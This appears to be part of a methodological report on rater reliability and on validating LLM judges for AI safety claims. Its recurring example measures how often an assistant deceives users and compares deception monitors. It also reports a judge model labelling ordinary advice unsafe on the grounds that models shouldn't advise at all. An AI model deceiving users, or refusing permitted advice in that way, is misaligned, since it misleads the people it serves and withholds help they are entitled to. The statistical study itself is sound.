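Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that many papers use averaged labels but report only how well individual raters agree. They compared the reliability of individual and averaged scores on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people scored the similarity of 353 pairs of words. They twice collected 13 new scores for every pair from crowdworkers. Krippendorff's alpha between the two collections was 0.574 for single scores and 0.940 for averages of 13 scores.

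The Spearman-Brown formula, published in 1910, predicts this improvement. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, then

**panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Here r is the share of the variation in labels due to real differences between items. The rest is noise that varies from rater to rater. Averaging k independent labels divides the noise by k without changing the differences between items. With r = 0.574, the formula gives 0.946 for 13 raters, close to the measured 0.940.

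For DICES-350, the set of 350 chatbot conversations that every rater judged for safety, Xu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.241. Treating this as the reliability of one rater, about 0.24 of the variation comes from the conversations and 0.76 is noise. Five raters reduce the noise to 0.15, so the reliability of their average is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.15), or about 0.61. Larger panels do better:

| Raters | Reliability of their average |
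|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 13 | 0.80 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 104 | 0.97 |

These values are approximate because the alpha covers all 123 original raters, including the 19 whom the dataset's creators rejected, and because the formula strictly applies to the intraclass correlation rather than to alpha. The formula applies only to averages, such as the share of raters who called a conversation unsafe. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. Researchers who use majority votes can collect labels from two panels and compare the results, or simulate a second panel by resampling the labels they have.

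Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of a single rater, which describes the labelling process, and the reliability of the panel, which describes the finished data. Thirteen raters with a confusing rubric could reach a panel reliability of 0.80, and a reader who saw only that number would not know that the rubric needed work.

### What a large panel leaves open

A reliability of 0.97 means that another 104 raters from the same population would give the conversations nearly the same averages. It doesn't show that the population is the right one. DICES-350 used a demographically balanced American panel, which may not match the users of any product. A panel from another country could be just as reliable yet produce different averages. The formula also counts a bias that all raters share as a real difference between items.

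Even 104 raters leave some doubt about individual conversations. If 60% of them call a reply unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the share of their population who would agree runs from about 51% to 69%.

More raters can't make up for too few items. If 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts are deceptive, the 95% interval for the deception rate is roughly 3% to 5.4%. If 4 of 100 are deceptive, the interval is roughly 1.6% to 9.8%, even if a thousand raters agree on every transcript.

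### When more items beat more raters

A labelling budget is the number of items (N) multiplied by the number of raters per item (K). With 3,000 labels, a laboratory could put one on each of 3,000 transcripts or three on each of 1,000. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, if the budget is large enough, one label per item is better for finding out which of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes, such as deception monitors) is more accurate. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, and one label per item was consistently best.

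When the total number of labels is fixed, collecting three per transcript instead of one can make it harder to tell which of two monitors is better. Suppose one monitor judges 90% of transcripts correctly and the other 85%, each rater is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Scored against single labels, the monitors appear to be right 74% and 71% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. A majority of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, which widens the gap to about 4 points, an increase by a factor of 1.3. But three labels per transcript leave a third as many transcripts, which increases the random error in the gap by a factor of about 1.7.

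The result holds only if the raters' errors don't favour the worse monitor. If a confident tone biases the raters and the worse monitor in the same way, collecting more single labels could increase confidence in the wrong winner. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for items that are expensive to obtain and for researchers who need a classifier's actual error rate. In the example, single labels rank the monitors correctly but put the better one's accuracy at 74% instead of 90%.

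The exception for actual rates covers many safety claims, because a laboratory that announces a 4% deception rate is reporting a quantity, not a ranking. In the earlier example, raters who mislabel a random 2% of transcripts report a deception rate of about 4% when the true rate is 2.1%. Labeling a million transcripts once each would only make that wrong figure more precise. Taking the majority of three labels per transcript would give 2.2%.

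The laboratory could get most of this benefit without tripling its budget. If it collected two more labels for each of the roughly 40 transcripts the first rater flagged, and kept only the flags that a majority upheld, the rate would fall to about 2.1% with about 80 extra labels. This works here because the raters make few random mistakes and deception is rare. If they often miss deception, the laboratory also needs to recheck a sample of the unflagged transcripts.

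### Simulated budgets

Researchers have run several simulations to explore how to divide a budget when raters genuinely disagree. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) generated artificial ratings that resembled real datasets and created two artificial models. Model A answered like the human raters, and model B was a distorted copy of A. The researchers then calculated a p-value, which is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

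For many common measures, five to ten responses per item were too few. With 1,000 items, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference between models A and B by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's scores and the human ones. Adding items helped more than adding raters when they counted how often A came closer than B to the human average. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, a few more ratings might change A's error to 0.11, but A would still be closer on that item.

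In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", with budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels. When they compared majority labels, one or very few raters per item usually worked best. In the simulation based on DICES-350, 1,000 labels were enough with one rater per item. When they compared the full spread of opinion on each item, 500 labels were enough, but with 80 raters per item.

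With 80 raters per conversation (K = 80), a budget of 500 labels covers only six conversations. In a simulation based on tweets about jobs, the best design put 240 labels on a single tweet. Samples this small work in the simulation because it mixes the same proportion of noise into every item, so any item can be used to detect that model B is worse. Real models, however, tend to fail on particular items. If 4% of transcripts are deceptive, a random sample of six will include none of them 78% of the time. The simulation results support using many raters per item when the spread of opinion matters, but they don't justify testing a model on a handful of conversations.

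### Keeping each rater's labels together

Both sets of simulations treated every label as if it came from a different person. In practice one rater labels many items, and a strict rater is strict about all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dealt with this by using a multi-level bootstrap, which imitates new studies by repeatedly drawing both items and raters from an existing dataset. For DICES-350 it works as follows:

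1. Draw N conversations at random from the 350, allowing repeats.
2. Draw K raters at random from the 123, also allowing repeats, and take each rater's labels for all the chosen conversations. These labels are the human reference.
3. Keep the same conversations and draw K raters again. Their labels stand in for model A, which therefore behaves like a second human panel.
4. Draw K raters once more for model B, and randomly alter a fraction of their labels. A perturbation of 0.3 means altering 30%.
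5. Score A and B against the reference and record the difference. For accuracy, the score is the share of conversations on which the most common label matches.
6. Repeat 1,000 times. Then do the same with the labels of A and B mixed together, so that neither is better, and calculate the p-value from how often the mixed differences exceed the unmixed ones.

For comparison, the researchers also ran a version that drew new raters for each conversation and so ignored who had given which label. The table shows the smallest budget that reached significance, with the best K for that budget:

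| Measure and perturbation | Rater identity kept | Rater identity ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 0.3 | 5,000 labels, K = 40, p = 0.045 | 5,000 labels, K = 40, p = 0.019 |
| Mean absolute error, 0.3 | 1,000 labels, K = 100, p = 0.032 | 1,000 labels, K = 40, p = 0.020 |
| Accuracy, 0.2 | Not significant with up to 50,000 labels | 25,000 labels, K = 20, p = 0.017 |
| Mean absolute error, 0.2 | 2,500 labels, K = 100, p = 0.039 | 1,000 labels, K = 80, p = 0.046 |

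At a perturbation of 0.3, ignoring rater identity lowered the p-value for accuracy from 0.045 to 0.019 with the same 5,000 labels on 125 conversations. This overstated the evidence because the analysis treated each person's 125 labels as independent. The mistake was more serious at a perturbation of 0.2, where ignoring identity would have led researchers to accept a design that couldn't reliably separate the models.

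The exact budgets are less certain than the direction of the effect. With 1,000 repetitions, simulation error alone could move a p-value of 0.045 by about 0.01 either way, enough to cross the threshold. The budget for accuracy also rose fivefold, from 1,000 labels in *Forest vs Tree* to 5,000, because the two methods simulate labels differently. Rater identity can't explain the rise, since the version that ignored identity also needed 5,000 labels.

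More items still beat more raters for accuracy on a dataset of toxic comments, where one rater per item (K = 1) was best. The necessary budget rose from 500 labels to 2,500 when the simulation kept together batches of comments rated by the same people. However, each comment had only about five raters, so a simulated panel of 40 repeated the same few people many times and couldn't show what 40 different people would have added.

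### Why raters need identifiers

The number of different raters matters separately from the number of labels per transcript. Suppose raters vary in strictness, so that the share of transcripts each would flag typically differs from the 4% average by two percentage points. If two raters each read the same 1,000 transcripts, the typical random error in the average rate is about 1.5 points. Doubling the number of transcripts hardly helps, because the same two people read them all. If ten raters instead read 200 transcripts each, every transcript still gets two labels, but the typical error falls to about 0.9 points.

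Readers can't distinguish these designs if a dataset lists only the labels for each transcript. A stable anonymous identifier, such as "rater 7", lets them count the raters, measure how strict each one is and keep each rater's labels together in the bootstrap. Simple versions of panel reliability don't need identifiers, but they can't show how much the result depends on a few people. Pandita and colleagues say a main constraint on their work is the shortage of datasets with persistent identifiers and many raters per item.

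Comparisons between groups have the same requirement. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed 582,400 safety answers from only 104 people in DICES-350. To test whether a demographic group differed from the rest, they randomly reassigned the raters' demographic profiles many times and checked how often a difference as large appeared. They kept each person's answers together. Shuffling individual answers could have made almost any small difference look significant.

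### Testing a second panel

Resampling can only reuse the people a laboratory has already recruited. To find out whether a different panel would agree, someone has to ask one. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a coefficient for this purpose. It extends Cohen's kappa by comparing only pairs of labels that come from different panels:

**cross-replication reliability = 1 − (observed disagreement between panels / disagreement expected by chance)**

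A low coefficient can mean that the two panels see the items differently, or only that raters disagree a lot within each panel. The researchers therefore also normalize the coefficient by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two panels' internal reliabilities. A normalized value near 1 means that raters agree across panels about as well as they do within them.

Wong and colleagues applied both versions to four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The platform, videos and form were the same in each city:

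| Emotion and cities | Reliability within each panel | Between panels | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For awe, the panels disagreed with each other mostly because raters disagreed within each panel. Contentment is more worrying because raters agreed reasonably well within each city, but the labels from one city didn't help predict those from the other. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of ten raters would have a reliability of 0.89 in Mexico City and 0.95 in Kuala Lumpur, yet the two sets of averages would still be unrelated. A laboratory that hired raters in only one city would have seen no sign of a problem. The coefficient can't show whether the raters saw the faces differently or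 understood the word differently.

Wong and colleagues suggest having a second panel of trusted raters, such as specialists or the researchers themselves, label a random subset of the items, with at least two labels per item. If the crowdworkers agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, they may be colluding or following oversimplified instructions. If they agree much less, the instructions may be unclear or the crowdworkers may be more varied. If both groups have similar internal agreement but agree little with each other, they are applying different standards. For rare behaviour, the subset should include extra flagged transcripts, because 50 random ones would contain only about two that are deceptive.

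### Whether laboratories can afford it

In response to concerns about cost, Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks* that about 1,000 labels can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters. They co-wrote all three simulation papers, and their figure comes from *Forest vs Tree*, which assumed independent labels. The later bootstrap needed at least five times as many labels for accuracy on DICES-350.

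Even 5,000 labels may be affordable for short texts. At two minutes each, they take about 167 hours, which would cost roughly $3,300 at $20 an hour, the average that Wong and colleagues' raters earned in Budapest. A company that trains large models can easily afford that, though not every university group can. Cost is a much stronger objection for long records of AI agents at work. If a specialist needs half an hour for each record and charges $100 an hour, 5,000 labels cost $250,000.

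When transcripts are expensive to label, a laboratory can put one label on most of them, recheck the flagged ones and a sample of the rest, and reserve a large panel for a small subset. Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several labels on a small sample to find ambiguities in the task before paying to label the full set. If that is still too expensive, the laboratory can make a narrower claim, such as that two named specialists found deception in 4% of these transcripts. Dividing the work among more raters adds some training costs but doesn't require more labels, and recording who gave each label costs almost nothing.

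## When human labels are used to validate an automated judge

Laboratories that use an LLM judge usually report how often its labels match human labels on a small sample, as evidence that readers can trust its labels on the rest of the data.

Suppose the invented laboratory has 10,000 new transcripts, and its judge flags 600 of them as deceptive. People label a random 100 of the 10,000 and agree with the judge on 95. The laboratory reports that its assistant deceived the user in 6% of transcripts, according to a judge that agrees with humans 95% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but the true deception rate could easily be 1.2%.

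### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can miss deception or flag honest transcripts, so it takes two numbers to describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive transcripts that it flags, and specificity is the share of honest transcripts that it leaves unflagged. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 118 of the transcripts are deceptive, these are the expected results:

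| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 106 | 12 | 118 |
| Honest | 494 | 9,388 | 9,882 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The judge catches most of the deception, but more than four in five of its flags are false. Even if the assistant never deceived anyone, this judge would report a deception rate of 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

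**corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Here the estimated true rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%. The numerator subtracts the rate of false flags the judge would raise if every transcript were honest, and the denominator rescales the result. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge tends to overstate the rate of rare behaviour and understate the rate of common behaviour. This judge overstates any true rate below a third.

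Small errors in specificity change the corrected rate a lot. If specificity were 0.96, the corrected rate would be 2.3%, and if it were 0.94, the rate would be zero. The laboratory has to estimate both accuracy figures from human labels, so Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With estimates from 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts, the 95% interval for the deception rate runs from 0 to about 5.2%. Running the judge on a million more transcripts would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Labelling another 900 honest transcripts would lower the upper end to 2.8%, but labelling another 900 deceptive ones would make almost no difference.

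The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. If people miss the same confident lies as the judge, the corrected rate won't include them either.

### How the laboratory drew the sample

The same judge can look excellent or poor depending on which transcripts people check. On a random sample, it should match accurate human labels about 95% of the time. But a random sample of 100 would contain only one deceptive transcript on average, and none 31% of the time, so many researchers include extra transcripts that the judge flagged. If people checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts, they would find about 18 deceptive ones among the flagged and probably none among the unflagged. The judge would then match their labels on 118 of 200 transcripts, or 59%.

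Both figures are correct, but readers can't interpret either without knowing how the researchers chose the sample and how many items of each class it contained. The second sample would also give an impossible corrected rate if the laboratory used it without weighting. Only 100 of its 182 honest transcripts are unflagged, so specificity would appear to be 0.55, and the corrected deception rate would be minus 71%. The laboratory should instead weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of the full set. Flagged transcripts make up 6% of the total and about 18% of them are deceptive, which gives a rate of about 1.1%, plus any deception among the unflagged ones.

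A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge is wrong. If people match the judge on 90 of 100 random items, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 83% to 94%. The number of unsafe items in the sample matters even more. A judge that misses 14% of unsafe items would still catch all 20 in a sample about one time in 20, so a perfect score on 20 items doesn't rule out a miss rate near 14%. At a deception rate of 1.2%, the laboratory would have to label about 1,700 random transcripts to find 20 deceptive ones.

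If raters find no deception in a sample of 100 unflagged transcripts, the rate among all 9,400 unflagged transcripts could still be as high as about 3%. That would be roughly 280 deceptive transcripts, more than twice as many as the whole set contains in this example.

### One judge for several models

Laboratories often validate a judge on one model's outputs and then use it to compare several models. The comparison is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on all of them. Suppose a second model also deceives in 1.2% of transcripts, but its confident style lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. The judge would flag 8% of its transcripts. If the laboratory applied the correction from the first model, it would report a rate of 3.5% for the second, about three times the rate for the first.

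Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. In one test, two judges marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler used a single correction for both models, one comparison confidently favoured the less accurate model. In simulations with a low J and a large difference in J between models, the shared correction gave worse comparisons than the raw judge labels did.

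Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with confidence intervals, before trusting a shared correction. The interval for the difference in J between the models should include zero, but with a small sample it can be wide enough to do so even if the judge treats the models differently.

An alternative method, PPI++, starts with the rate that people found in their sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's flag rate differs between the sample and the full set. PPI++ held up much better in Fiedler's simulations because it uses human labels for each model separately. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because methods like PPI++ can be biased when the human-labelled sample contains a different mix of items from the full set. The choice depends on the sample. A laboratory with a random sample from every model can use PPI++. If it has deliberately collected extra deceptive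 transcripts from elsewhere, the Rogan-Gladen correction is safer, provided the judge is as accurate on those transcripts as on the deceptive ones in the full set.

### What a constant answer would score

The laboratory's judge agrees with accurate labels about 95% of the time, but a program that answered "not deceptive" to everything would agree 98.8% of the time. This constant-answer baseline is the share of the most common label, so papers can easily report it.

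Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, reports it for a pilot benchmark. The benchmark's 18 items test, for example, whether a model treats a quoted command as an instruction. Three small open models produced 54 responses, and one of those models then judged all of them. Reynolds, who had written the items, also labelled every response:

| Label | Judge's agreement | Constant answer | Less common labels matched |
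|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 of 11 partial successes |
| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 3 of 7 noncompliant |
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0 of 11 with a risk |
| Type of risk | 83.3% | 81.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 2 of 2 |
| Cause of failure | 77.8% | 66.7% | 6 of 18 |

The judge clearly beat the constant answer only on the cause of failure. It did worse than the constant answer on safety risk, where it didn't match Reynolds's label for any of the 11 responses that carried a risk. Readers couldn't have learned this from an agreement rate of 72.2% alone.

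The effective sample is also smaller than 54 responses, because three models answered each of the 18 items and their answers are not independent. Reynolds therefore calculated intervals by resampling items instead of responses. For safety risk, the 95% interval for kappa ran from −0.09 to 0.33, which includes zero, the kappa that always giving the same answer would produce.

One person wrote the items and supplied all the labels, and the judge was a small model, so the pilot provides little evidence about how stronger judges perform. Reynolds presents it as a way to find faults in items and judges, and advises against using it to rank models. It does show how much more informative an agreement rate can be when reported with a baseline and a count of the less common labels.

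### Different criteria, different judges

A judge that is reliable for one kind of harm may be unreliable for another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges applied six yes-or-no criteria to the same responses. One set of 300 responses involved advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people. Another set of 56 involved violence, crime and similar subjects. These are the results in English for three of the criteria:

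| Criterion | Advice and decisions: overlap, alpha | Violence and crime: overlap, alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74%, −0.04 | 92%, 0.60 |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8%, 0.40 | 95%, 0.90 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85%, 0.19 | 54%, 0.03 |

On advice and decisions, the judges gave the same safety label about three quarters of the time, no more often than expected by chance. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges labeled most of them safe. A laboratory could therefore report a high or low rate of unsafe advice depending on which judge it chose.

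Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results show that a validation result applies only to the criterion and type of content that people checked. They don't show which judge was right, because the researchers collected no human labels. The study also gives a reason to include responses with omissions in the validation sample. In the responses the researchers read themselves, the judge Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at detecting appropriate content than missing warnings. It called one response safe in English and unsafe in Hindi, citing the lack of warnings only in Hindi.

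### What people saw and what they checked

Human labels are a fair test of a judge only if people choose them independently of the judge. Suppose people working alone would disagree with the judge on 10 of 100 transcripts. If they see the judge's label first and adopt it on half of those 10, agreement rises from 90% to 95% even though the judge hasn't improved. A paper should report whether people saw the judge's label or its explanation before choosing their own label.

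Information can leak to the judge as well. In the first run of Reynolds's pilot, the judge could see a description of the expected behaviour for each item. Reynolds later ran three judges with and without that description. With it, the strongest judge identified 6 of the 7 noncompliant responses and agreed with 92.6% of the policy labels. Without it, that judge identified 3 of the 7 and agreed with 75.9% of the labels, well below the 85.2% agreement achieved by the constant answer. If a judge will have no answer key when it labels the full set, researchers should validate it without one.

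The way researchers settle disputes can also raise agreement. They often re-examine only the items on which the person and the judge disagreed. If the two disagreed on 10 of 100 items and the person concedes 5, agreement rises from 90% to 95%. The person may have been right to concede, but nobody has rechecked the other 90 items, where both may have made the same mistake. The paper should report agreement before and after the review, and reviewers should also recheck some of the agreed items without knowing which items were disputed.

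Researchers may also validate a judge on the same sample they used to choose it. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, studied whether chatbots change their advice according to the user's name. They used one LLM judge to score how technical each response was and another to score how helpful it was. For each quality, they reported the judge that correlated best with the human scores. This is a sensible way to choose a judge, but the reported correlation will tend to be too high because the judge was chosen partly for its chance agreement with that sample. Measuring the correlation on a new sample would give a fairer estimate.

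The same study discloses that its validation used human scores for 198 responses, a 5% sample that the researchers drew at random within each topic and user group. All 198 came from one of the three chatbots in the study, and Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish how reliable the judges are for the other two. Four of the five raters also co-wrote the paper.

Finally, people may check only the individual labels from which the published result is calculated. Abeliuk and colleagues checked scores for individual responses, but their findings concern differences between groups of users. A judge can score individual responses fairly well and still favour one group slightly, which would be enough to create a small difference. One of Reynolds's measures counts a pair of related items as passed only if both responses succeed at the task and comply with policy, so each result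 depends on four labels. If each label is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. Researchers should also calculate the final figure from the human labels and compare it with the judge's.

### When a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other

Researchers often argue that an automated judge can replace people if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) makes a careful version of this argument. Three people and 54 LLM judges scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. The people's average kappa with each other was 0.801. The researchers calculated each judge's kappa with each person separately and classed 23 judges as "human-like" because their averages were close enough to the human average.

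The argument is reasonable for that task, because people and judges were comparing answers with a key and the people agreed closely. It can fail badly when the behaviour is rare. The two raters in the earlier example each flagged 40 of 1,000 transcripts and shared 20 of those flags, so they agreed on 960 transcripts. A judge that never flags anything would also agree with each of them on 960.

That judge would be easy to detect with kappa, because its kappa would be zero, while the raters' is 0.48. But kappa can also be misleading. Suppose another judge flags all 60 transcripts that either rater flagged, plus 20 that neither did. Its kappa with each rater is 0.65, so it agrees with each rater more than the raters agree with each other. Yet its labels would give a deception rate of 8%, when the laboratory's rate after adjudication was 4%.

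Averaging the human scores can make a judge look even better. In the study by Abeliuk and colleagues, the judges' scores correlated with the average of three human scores at 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness, while the scores of pairs of people correlated at only about 0.31 and 0.15. The researchers point out that this is probably because averages are less noisy than individual scores.

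The size of this effect can be estimated. If r is the typical correlation between two people, a judge's correlation with the average of k people is

**correlation with one person × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))**

Applied in reverse, the formula gives correlations of roughly 0.41 and 0.28 between the judges and a single person. Averaging therefore accounts for a little over half of the judges' apparent advantage. Choosing the best judge on the same sample may account for some of the rest. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes equally reliable raters.

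Comparing a judge with a majority vote can also make it look better than a single human rater when it is only as accurate. Suppose three people and a judge each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of the people agree 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with their majority 74% of the time.

Agreement with human labels can justify using an automated judge in place of one rater, but not a whole group of raters. Researchers should compare the judge with individual people on the same items, and agreement should be similar for each class, including the rare one. People also need to agree with each other well enough for their labels to be useful, so matching a human kappa of 0.2 is weak evidence for the judge. Even if the judge meets these conditions, when it labels all 10,000 transcripts and is slightly too strict, there is no more lenient rater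 to offset its error.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with individual people into a formal test. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how well that person's label matches the other people's labels, and how well the judge's label does.
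2. Find the share of items on which the person matched the others at least as well as the judge did, and the share on which the judge matched them at least as well as the person did. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract the judge's share from the person's, which cancels out the ties. The judge beats this person if the difference is significantly smaller than an allowance, ε, which reflects the cost of human labels.
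4. Repeat for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. If the judge beats at least half of the people, the researchers may use it in place of a human annotator.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A judge can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces, so a paper that reports a pass should state ε.

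They tested six models on ten datasets. With suitable prompts, at least one model passed on nine of them. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot conversations, when the prompts contained no examples. The usual agreement rates would have suggested that GPT-4o would pass, because it matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. Its failure doesn't prove that it was worse than the experts, since a small sample may not contain enough evidence for a pass.

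The basic test can pass a judge that never detects a rare behaviour. Suppose three experts agree perfectly that 4 of 100 transcripts are deceptive, and the judge flags none. It ties with each expert on 96 transcripts and loses on 4, so the experts' advantage is 0.04. That is significantly below an allowance of 0.2, or even 0.1, so the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for unbalanced labels, and suggest a pass mark above half when the stakes are high. A laboratory that studies deception should use both.

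Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label or, for numerical scores, the average. That suits a task in which disagreement is mostly error. But if a minority of raters notices a harm that the others overlooked, the ideal judge still gives the majority label. Calderon and colleagues offer another variant of the test that gives weight to minority opinions.

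*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement is at most slightly lower than in the all-human panel. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the cases studied, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

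### When more than one label is defensible

All these methods treat a mismatch as someone's mistake. But a rater may think two labels are reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that these forced choices can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge.

Suppose 30 of 100 responses are borderline, so that "harmful" and "not harmful" are both defensible, and human raters choose "not harmful" when torn. Judge A labels all 30 "harmful" and labels the other 70 correctly. Judge B labels the 30 "not harmful", as the raters do, but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong. Judge B agrees with the raters 90% of the time and judge A only 70%, even though all of judge A's labels are defensible.

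Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. The laboratory then needs a policy for borderline cases. If it wants to block any response that most raters could reasonably call harmful, judge A is right every time. If it wants to block only clear cases, judge A blocks 30 responses too many. Papers should state which policy a validation figure is based on, because the same human labels can support either judge.

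The researchers illustrated the problem with online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the recorded options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the data didn't show how many of those raters would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried several assumptions and measured how often each judge's decision to allow or block a comment matched the decision based on the human ratings:

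| Share who would also have accepted "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the best agreement with the majority label, so a standard validation would have selected it. But the raters were never asked the question that would determine whether it was the better judge. Mistral Small's scores don't necessarily show good judgment either, because a judge that blocked nearly every comment would produce the same pattern. A baseline that always gives the same answer would have helped here as well.

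If collecting response sets is too much work, researchers can instead add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it.

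## What documentation frameworks ask for, and a minimum list

To check a published deception rate, a reader needs facts that only the laboratory has, such as how many people labelled each transcript and whether they knew which model had produced it. Researchers have designed at least a dozen templates and checklists for disclosing such facts. Most have another main purpose, such as describing a dataset or auditing a company, so each covers only part of what a reader needs to check a safety claim.

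### What each framework covers

Several frameworks cover how to document datasets. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 so that people who use a collection of texts would know whose language and judgments it contains. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its format from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it performs. In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) focused on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, and objected to the habit of treating them as interchangeable. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Croissant-RAI, which puts this kind of information into named fields that software can find.

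Other frameworks describe the rating or the evaluation. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which Jan Kottner and colleagues published in 2011, come from medicine. *HEDS 3.0*, by Belz and Thomson (2024), is the third version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for a single experiment in which people judge a language system's output. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), focuses mainly on the auditors who run an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), combines existing records of models, benchmarks and results into one public resource.

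*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICML) provides a checklist for human baselines and uses it to review 115 of them. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. The same concern applies to safety claims that compare models with people, such as claims about flattery.

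Finally, some conferences have authors complete a checklist for each paper. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has one, and so does the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which covers language-processing research. According to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the ACL version drew largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

The table gives the main questions about raters, with some of the original wording:

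| Framework | Subject | What it asks about raters |
|---|---|---|
| GRRAS | Reliability studies in medicine | Number, training and experience; independence; blinding; agreement with its uncertainty |
| Data statements | Language datasets | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training |
| Datasheets (Gebru and colleagues) | Datasets of any kind | "how much were crowdworkers paid"; ethical review; consent and how to withdraw it |
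| CrowdWorkSheets (Díaz and colleagues) | Crowdsourced labels | "who is annotating the data, and why is that important?" |
| HEDS 3.0 (Belz and Thomson) | One human evaluation | "Were any of the researchers running the experiment among the participants?"; recruitment, training, quality checks, aggregation and agreement |
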